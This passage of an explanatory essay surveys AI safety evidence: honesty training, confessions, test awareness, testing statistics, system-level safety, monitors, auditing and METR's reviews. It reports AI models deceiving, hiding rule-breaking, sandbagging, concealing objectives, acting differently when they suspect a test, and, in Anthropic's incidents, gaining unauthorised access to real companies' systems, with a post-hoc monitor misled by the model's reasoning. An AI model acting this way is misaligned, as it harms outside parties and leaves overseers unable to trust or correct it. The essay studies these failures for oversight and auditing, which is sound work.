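The basic method is to train the model on desired behaviour, which is the main work of post-training. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses, making such responses more likely. The model then attempts tasks, which a person, a program or another model scores, and further training strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an additional step before these two, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that reflect the company's written principles. All three steps reduced misbehaviour in "honeypot" tests, staged situations that give a model the chance to do something harmful.

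Training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, so the grader is the weak point. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* notes that some training data reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. As an experimental remedy, OpenAI has the model write a second report, called a confession, about whether it followed its instructions. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This method reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that was supposed to count things but added made-up numbers to its sentences, then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and hid it in 4.4% of cases.

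In adversarial training, people or other models search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Developers pair those inputs with the responses they want, train the model on the pairs, and then repeat the process. This can work well against known attacks, but the model may learn to avoid getting caught. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden bad behaviour, tried to train it away by this method, and found that the model became better at hiding it.

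Interpretability research tries to get around that problem by examining the model's internals. Researchers record the numbers a network computes as it runs and look for patterns associated with a particular idea. They can then alter a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The Jerusalem Post describes an Anthropic method that turns these numbers into readable text. In simulated blackmail tests, the text sometimes indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested but had not said so. The translation can be wrong, so for now the method is more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for ruling them out.

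Formal verification offers much greater certainty, but about far fewer properties of a system. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does so for every permitted input. Nobody can do this for a whole dosing agent, partly because nobody can write "the right dose for this patient" as a formula. But a hospital could place a small program between the agent and the insulin pump to block any dose above the patient's limit, and engineers could prove that it blocks every such dose. The proof would not protect a patient whose limit was entered incorrectly or who got too little insulin.

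### Does training against deception work?

The evidence is mixed, and some of it is very imprecise. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents in situations where they had a reason to deceive, such as handling a complaint from a customer to whom the business owed a refund. One model deceived in 21% of cases before honesty training, and in 18% or 17% afterwards, depending on the training method. For the first method, the 95% interval for the change ran from a 19-percentage-point decrease in deception to a 14-point increase, so the training may have helped a lot or done harm.

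*Four Bridges* tried adversarial honesty training and steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. The two remedies reduced deception to about the same rate, but the other players believed the steered model's warnings more often. The honesty-trained model gave shorter warnings, which they sometimes doubted, and a truthful warning doesn't protect someone who ignores it.

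All such results depend on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluations. For its honeypot experiments, Anthropic used models whose initial training ended before it published the scenario, so their training data could not have included it, but the models could still have inferred that the situation was staged. When auditing models in simulated deployments, Anthropic took its main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned being tested, and conceded that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

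*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tried to measure how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would miss more than a third of the unsafe actions it would take when it suspected nothing. But the comparison was not an experiment, and the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both raised suspicion and prompted caution. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test, considered refusing, and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

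### Three million clean trials

Even with a model that behaves the same everywhere, testing is a slow way to show that a failure is rare. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

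(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

In the Shanghai insulin trial, none of the 149 patients had a severely low blood-sugar reading. Even if the software had dosed all of them, that result would only have ruled out rates above about 2% of patients. To show that an agent gives a lethal dose less than once in a million, testers would need about three million doses without a lethal one. A hospital giving 1,000 doses a day would take more than eight years to reach that number, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then. One lethal dose during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million doses.

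The trials also have to resemble real use. Testing a system on three million rewordings of the same thousand cases would measure its performance on those cases thoroughly, but would provide very little evidence about how it would handle a patient with a rare kidney disease.

Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this through test flights alone would take about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers instead analyse components separately and add backups, which they can do because they know a good deal about how the components fail. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI lacks the stable conditions and well-defined failures that would make such a target meaningful. The possible inputs to a general-purpose model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests could cover them. Navaie also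 looked for independent checks of the central claim in ten alignment papers and found none, though with so few papers, the true share with such checks could be as high as 27.8%.

Small failure rates matter more when an agent works through many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the job, the chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such jobs, the agent would need to succeed on 99.99% of steps, which means a hundred times fewer errors.

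Real agents can do better than 37%, because they sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult jobs and leave the rest untouched. But clustering makes backups less effective. Two checkers that each miss 1% of wrong doses will together miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but still 1% if they miss the same doses. Pan and colleagues cite recent evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together.

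### What greater capability improves by itself

Some of these properties may improve as developers build more capable models, whether or not anyone works on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on twelve ordinary benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge into a single capability score. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on various safety benchmarks. A correlation near 100% means the two rankings almost coincide, and a negative one means more capable models tended to score as less safe.

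| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Low calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (inputs crafted to defeat safeguards), three kinds | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores on those benchmarks as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scaling up models will not solve.

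The models in that study are now very old, and its correlations describe how they differed when developers were putting more effort into some properties than others. Calibration was only weakly correlated with capability in 2024 and has since improved noticeably. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for it deliberately. If so, the low correlation in 2024 pointed to a problem that developers could solve by working on it directly.

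Some of the modest reliability gain that Rabanser and colleagues report may just be a gain in accuracy. They use the Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's confidence estimates are, for one third of their overall reliability score. In the older study, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as confidence estimates that match whether the answers are correct.

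Later work makes it harder to say what scale improves. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), researchers trained models in settings where harmful behaviour could earn a reward. Larger and more capable models were safer in one setting and more harmful in another. The difference came from details such as the role assigned to the model and hints that it could game the reward. The only safety benchmark that predicted which models would behave harmfully was a measure of flattery, and it did so only in settings where flattery was close to the rewarded behaviour.

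Average accuracy is still the part of technical trustworthiness most likely to improve without help from safety researchers. Consistency on short questions may also improve without their help. Claude Fable's score on the sixteen-answer measure rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from general capability rather than targeted training. Letting a model reason for longer also helps with some tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised its score on questions about images only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The evidence of progress on long tasks is much weaker.

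Discrimination, resistance to manipulation and knowing whose instructions to follow probably need dedicated work. More capable models handle Lia and Dipta's hazards somewhat better, but general ability has not fixed the problem in a model that passes 96.6% of tasks in a tidy world and 56.0% in a messy one.

Pursuit of the intended goal is the component there is least reason to expect to improve by itself. Greater ability helps a model infer what people want, as the high score for recognising moral norms suggests, but the model can infer this correctly and still do something else. The same ability could help it detect when it is being tested, so a fall in observed misbehaviour might mean either that the model has improved or that the test has stopped working.

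## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system around it

Developers who test a model for accuracy, calibration or deception treat safety as a property the model keeps from one use to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is mostly a mistake. If they are right, developers should redirect much of the effort they put into training models to refuse dangerous requests.

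### Why a model cannot recognise a phishing email

They start from the claim that whether an output does harm depends on how someone uses it. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link or file, can have the same wording as an honest reminder about a deadline. Only the linked page or the attachment is malicious. They add that the model often lacks this context, and that an attacker can withhold it by asking only for the email.

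So training cannot teach a model to refuse the phishing emails and write the honest ones. Its developer must either let it help some attackers or stop it from writing emails. The same problem arises with facts, since a question about how much insulin is dangerous could come from a nurse or a poisoner. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarise true news stories for a propagandist to present misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones.

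None of these attackers needs a jailbreak, so the argument would still hold if researchers made a model's refusals impossible to get around.

The weaker step is from "the model lacks context" to "fixing the model won't work". Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, because they considered such images harmful in any context. They withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. But they accept that developers can reasonably have a model refuse all nude images, which solves the problem without the model needing to know the context. A blanket refusal works if honest users lose little by it, which would not be true of refusing to write any emails.

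The claim that models lack context has also become less true since March 2024. An agent that builds a web page, writes the email and sends it has the whole scheme in its context. But an attacker can still split the work across several accounts so that no single run of the model contains all of it.

### Where the money would go

On this view, most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites stop phishing no matter who wrote the message. Companies that host models would watch for suspicious accounts, because hundreds of requests reveal more about a user than one does. Red teams would find out what new things a model lets attackers do, so that defenders have time to prepare. They would no longer ask whether anyone could misuse the model, since the answer is always yes.

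Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead that work. A developer that finds that its model can run a cyberattack, and can't prevent this, would have to admit to releasing the model anyway, so it has a reason not to look. They also want people to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from existing models and other tools. They considered this risk low for openly released models that search software for weaknesses. Models have since become much better at hacking, so that judgement needs redoing.

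Money taken from work on models does not necessarily go to auditors, courts or certifiers. It could fund an email scanner, which is also engineering. Of these proposals, only outside red teaming and reporting rules for hosts clearly belong to the institutional programme.

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law, replied that safety is sometimes a model property. He argued that some measures work best inside the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that aligning models is useless and confine their argument mainly to misuse. For misuse, looking outside the model first seems a sensible default.

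### A wrong goal goes wherever the model goes

If an insulin agent aims for charts with no gaps instead of healthy patients, giving it more information about a patient will not fix this, and another hospital that buys the agent will get the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument is weaker for failures such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task.

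The system around a model still affects how much harm a bad model can do. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever the model is, the worst it can do is give the wrong label. That system is safe because it can do almost nothing. The more a hospital lets an agent do, the more it depends on the model. For example, a program that blocks excessive insulin doses still leaves the agent free to choose a bad dose below the limit.

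### Upstream and downstream safety

Two groups of specialists have emerged, one working on the model and the other on the system around it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on a model's general abilities and tendencies "upstream" and work on a system in a particular use "downstream".

Downstream safety, the older discipline, dates from about 1950. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate, and work back to the faults that could cause it. They then add controls so that no single fault can lead to harm. The right controls depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

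Upstream safety starts from what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and relies mainly on testing and adjusting the model.

Neither approach is enough for a frontier model in a hospital. Downstream engineers may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while McDermid and colleagues note upstream tests in which jailbreaks succeeded tens of percent of the time. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how the model is used, and upstream tests mostly leave this out. But downstream engineers cannot trace faults through a frontier model as they would through a pump.

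McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream tests should identify the general ways a model goes wrong, and that downstream engineers should work out what each would mean in their own setting. For example, models often do worse in conditions unlike their training data, so a company taking a self-driving car from France to Germany would check which road signs differ in meaning or size. The results would go into one safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case would have separate parts for the general model, the version adapted to the task and the whole system.

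The proposal is sensible, but it is still a research plan. It also requires someone to know what the uses are. McDermid and colleagues found it hard to analyse even an electric car motor without knowing whether it would drive one wheel or a whole axle.

### Changing the rules and the minds separately

Engineers usually use a design diagram to decide whether a safety property comes from the model or its surroundings. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested the question by experiment in *Where Reliability Lives*. They built a simulated mining settlement in which software called a ledger checks every act an inhabitant attempts against the state of the simulated world, then accepts or refuses it. They call the ledger and its rules an "institution", but it has no auditors or courts and is closer to a program that blocks excessive insulin doses.

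In the first half of the study, the researchers kept the inhabitants' minds the same and changed the rules for weighing evidence. Saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night, and an automated tribunal then had to decide why a tunnel face had collapsed. One rule let it distinguish a sudden alarm from a long-standing one. The tribunal blamed an innocent cause or person in 44 of 107 sabotage cases without this rule and in 4 with it. It left 28 cases unexplained with or without the rule, so the rule had not simply made it more cautious. When they degraded the rule in other runs, false accusations rose about tenfold, but the number of verdicts stayed the same and one routine indicator of the tribunal's health improved.

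In the second half, the researchers kept the rules the same and altered the inhabitants' minds. They removed parts of the minds, shut them down mid-task, replaced them with a language model and gave them a false report. Inhabitants that believed the report made roughly 900 pointless attempts per run to act on it, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 of these attempts. Those set to distrust the report's source made none.

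Five properties held in every run:

- The settlement had a single accepted history.
- The ledger gave a reason for every refusal.
- Inhabitants could recover their duties from the record.
- The ledger never accepted the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepted a false claim that work was finished.

The ledger was built to reject invalid acts, so it is unsurprising that it did. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also build databases to stay consistent, and that it is still worth testing whether the databases do so under load. This is a fair answer for the rejections, but not for the claims of finished work. All 2,581 such claims by the language model were true, so the test couldn't show whether the ledger would reject a false one.

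The study covers one invented world, with only three runs per condition in the second half, and it never changed rules and minds at the same time. More importantly for frontier AI, no agent tried to bypass the ledger, which can reject only actions submitted to it.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Real models have acted outside the boundaries meant to contain them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation company had built all four tests, in which the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a practice machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

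When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with changed evidence or instructions and found different faults in different models.

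Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was authorised. In replays it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture fairly well, since it behaved much better once it had the missing context. However, it had almost never questioned its assumption that the attack was authorised.

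Claude Mythos 5 already had most of the context it needed. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of cases. The researchers then replayed the incident with stronger signs of reality added just before the model committed to a harmful plan. These signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time. It abandoned that route only when told unmistakably that the target was live, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Adding context is therefore a poor remedy when a model notices the evidence but continues anyway.

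These findings come from Anthropic, which trained the models, although they are more critical of the company than its first account was. Anthropic has also agreed to give the evaluator METR access to staff and records for an independent investigation.

### Which repair would have prevented them?

Sealing the tests off from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, because the models could not have reached anyone. Anthropic also examined several other fixes.

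| Repair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Live monitors that block attempts to leave the test | Caught these behaviours reliably |
| Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it may touch | Stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, 40% if it came three steps earlier |
| Letting an internal research model give up without penalty | It always gave up within four steps of finding its target gone |
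| More training on respecting limits | Average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, against 4.1 for Mythos 5 (1 is best, 10 is worst) |
| Using newer models | Severely harmful actions in 31% to 33% of simulated runs, against 82% for Mythos 5 |

Letting a model give up is a repair that is easy to overlook. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried eight times to stop, but another configuration error prevented it.

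Sealing is the surest repair, but it is possible only when an agent does not need the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions. An insulin agent also needs connections, at least to patients' records and the pump.

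Monitors can protect an agent that has to stay connected, but some share the model's weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same biased written reasoning that misled the model also led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when researchers removed it.

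Better training would have made the worst incident less likely. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. Employees found a version without this training more usable, and the company released that version, a choice it now calls a mistake. Still, the newer models' failure rate of about a third is far too high for training to be the only protection. The real danger may be lower than this rate suggests, because the test was designed to provoke harm and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

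A safety review of finished products would have come too late, because these tests took place before release. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) had already criticized many policy proposals for not addressing the realities of creating powerful AI safely. Someone has to check the conditions in which developers and their partners test models, as well as the products they sell.

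Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task is possible. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). These precautions require diligence and someone to check that testers take them, but no new research. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stops when the precautions fail.

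## Auditing

An auditor could check those precautions. For example, if an evaluation company states that its test machines have no route to the internet, an outside engineer could try to connect from one of them and publish the result. AI developers would have a reason to believe the statement if the attempt failed, and the company would have a reason to close the connection before a model finds it if the attempt succeeded.

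### From a claim to a reason to rely on it

An audit needs a claim specific enough to be shown false. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders mostly measured models and rarely checked what companies said about them, partly because the companies' statements were too vague to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a reviewer more to check. It divides the argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

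The auditor then needs evidence, including evidence the company would rather withhold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The auditor also needs to be free to choose the tests, because someone who only reruns the company's tests will miss whatever the company missed.

The published opinion has to explain what the auditor left out, because a hospital cannot check the evidence for itself. The result also has to have consequences for the developer. If hospitals buy the same insulin agent whatever the auditor finds, and no regulator or insurer reacts, the developer has little reason to fix anything.

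Even an honest, competent audit can mislead if it examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The auditor may test a developer's best-behaved public model while employees use a riskier one internally. Or the developer may loosen a filter after the audit, leaving the same model with weaker protection. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights poorly secured, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

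### Four levels of assurance

An audit's value depends on what the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
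| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
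| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident computing records, hardware samples and sites inspected at short notice | Very little, such as that well-studied encryption has no unknown flaw | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

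At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests it described and followed its own rule for releasing the model. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

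They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The hospital should probably want AAL-2, because it is the lowest level at which an auditor compares written policy with actual practice in any depth and checks that the model tested is the one customers get.

Several million dollars a year is small compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to build a leading system, so cost is unlikely to keep developers from reaching the higher levels. The likelier obstacles are that companies are reluctant to open their records, some of the methods do not exist yet, and few people are qualified to do the work.

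### The audit gap

Rules may assume more access than auditors have. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call the difference the "audit gap". Their scale of access runs from observing a model's behaviour, through reading company documents and examining some of the model's internals, to examining all of its internals. For each rule, they estimate the access needed to verify the claims it covers and compare this with the access that independent evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025.

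All seven main cases had a gap. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to having none, because it breaks many of its requirements into items that ordinary tests can settle. The European Union's AI Act has a gap that better access arrangements could close. California's SB 53 got the worst rating because it presumes access that no independent evaluator routinely has.

SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They must disclose how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that SB 53 kept the safety claims and "dropped the teeth". That is a slight overstatement, since California can still seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation,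 including a false statement about risk. But the state can penalize a false statement only if someone discovers it, and the law doesn't assign anyone to check.

California is still deciding how to carry out the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to influence AI governance well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding, because companies that sign it must obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

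Requiring audits does not guarantee that they happen. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The law leaves employers to judge whether their tools are covered, so outsiders cannot tell which of the other 373 were breaking it.

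The size of an audit gap depends on how one reads the rule. SB 53 requires a developer to assess and disclose its risks, but does not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that their ratings are partly judgements about what evaluators ought to be able to see. They checked only four of their 21 instruments, including SB 53, against the legal texts. The idea of an audit gap is probably more useful for reading an audit report than for grading laws. A hospital can ask what access someone would need to confirm each sentence of the report, and whether the auditor had that access.

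### Why a clean test cannot rule out a hidden aim

A single success, such as writing a working cyberattack, is enough to show an auditor that a model has a capability. Failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because a better prompt might have worked or the model might have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

Hidden objectives are harder still to detect. A model that hides its objective in every test produces the same test record as a model with no hidden objective. Adding tests does not help, because whatever made the model behave well in earlier tests will make it behave well in new ones too.

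Bayes' rule, which gave the value of a certificate, also shows how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit would expose a share d of the models that have one. Suppose also that it never accuses an innocent model. After a clean audit:

chance of a hidden objective = 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

If the audit exposes 90% of such models, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.1%. If it exposes half, the chance falls to 5.3%. If it exposes none because the models always hide successfully, the chance stays at 10%, however many weeks the auditor spent.

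Nobody knows d for a frontier model. It probably falls as models get better at recognising tests, but it need not be zero. Anthropic's models attacked real companies during tests and left records of it. The phrase "cannot verify" in Seth and Sankarapu's title is right if verifying means establishing that no hidden objective exists. Passing behavioural tests can still lower the odds of one if some models with hidden objectives fail them. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

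### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from a model's internals. One tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the numbers inside a running network for something such as deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Despite those impressive figures, most of the probe's alarms could be false, because deception may be rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches about 97. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. An auditor with time to investigate 1,096 alarms could still use the probe, but a hospital could not let it block insulin orders by itself.

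The researchers also knew which responses were deceptive because they had built the scenarios. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and auditors cannot label examples of an objective they do not suspect.

Another experiment came closer to a real audit. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and teams tried to find it. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the training data. This is encouraging, but the difference in data access makes it hard to say how much the tools contributed.

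An auditor's tools can have blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test of activation oracles, which are models that researchers train to describe in words what is happening inside another model. Fornasiere and colleagues made one model fixated on Italian food and another fixated on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 models that were hiding secret words. An auditor who builds an oracle from the suspect model may therefore miss the problem the audit is meant to find.

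Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these methods are immature, and propose a voluntary trial. The developer would supply three kinds of evidence: a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes. An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three inside a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores in advance. Parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. For models above about 405 billion, they call the full version aspirational.

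A larger problem than the trial's size is that it accepts only claims the verifier can settle with a set of test cases. The worked example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective would not qualify. A successful trial would therefore make the claim about refusals more credible but would do little to settle whether the model has hidden objectives. For now, internal evidence can raise an auditor's chance of catching a bad model, perhaps by a lot, but it cannot support a claim that a model has no hidden problems.

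### Who pays the auditor

Auditors can favour a client without being corrupt. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half imagined that they had been hired by a company doing business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the audited company's accounts followed the rules. No real money depended on the answers. A real fee might increase the bias, though auditors doing real audits also have to worry about lawsuits and inspections.

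A field experiment on pollution provides stronger evidence. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to undergo yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants, randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

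- Each plant got an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest people.

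Central payment would be fairly easy to adopt in AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues discuss funding from insurers, a regulator's pool or an industry levy, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend one. They would require outside funding only at AAL-3 and above. They note that accountants commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor would struggle to keep every client below that share.

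Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of specialist organisations audit frontier AI. Repeat checks work only for some claims. A second auditor can rerun a benchmark or check whether a company followed its release rule, but nobody can directly measure a model's objectives, so the Gujarat result is least useful for the most serious risks.

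The experiment also tested the changes as a package, so copying only the central fund may not produce the same result. Truthful audits led to cleaner air partly because Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could shut a plant down, which gave plant owners reason to fear the audits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI evaluators often depend on developers for access, which can influence an auditor much as a fee does. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten business days of access to the model. It could also review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final text, but an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

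METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

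The reason an audit finds low risk matters more than the finding itself. Risk that is low because the safeguards work may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models cannot do enough damage, each new model weakens the case. A hospital manager who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this distinction.

The review was also limited as an audit. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could examine the reasoning but had to trust the facts. In that respect, the review fell below AAL-1, which includes hands-on testing. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Even this limited access was useful, because examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

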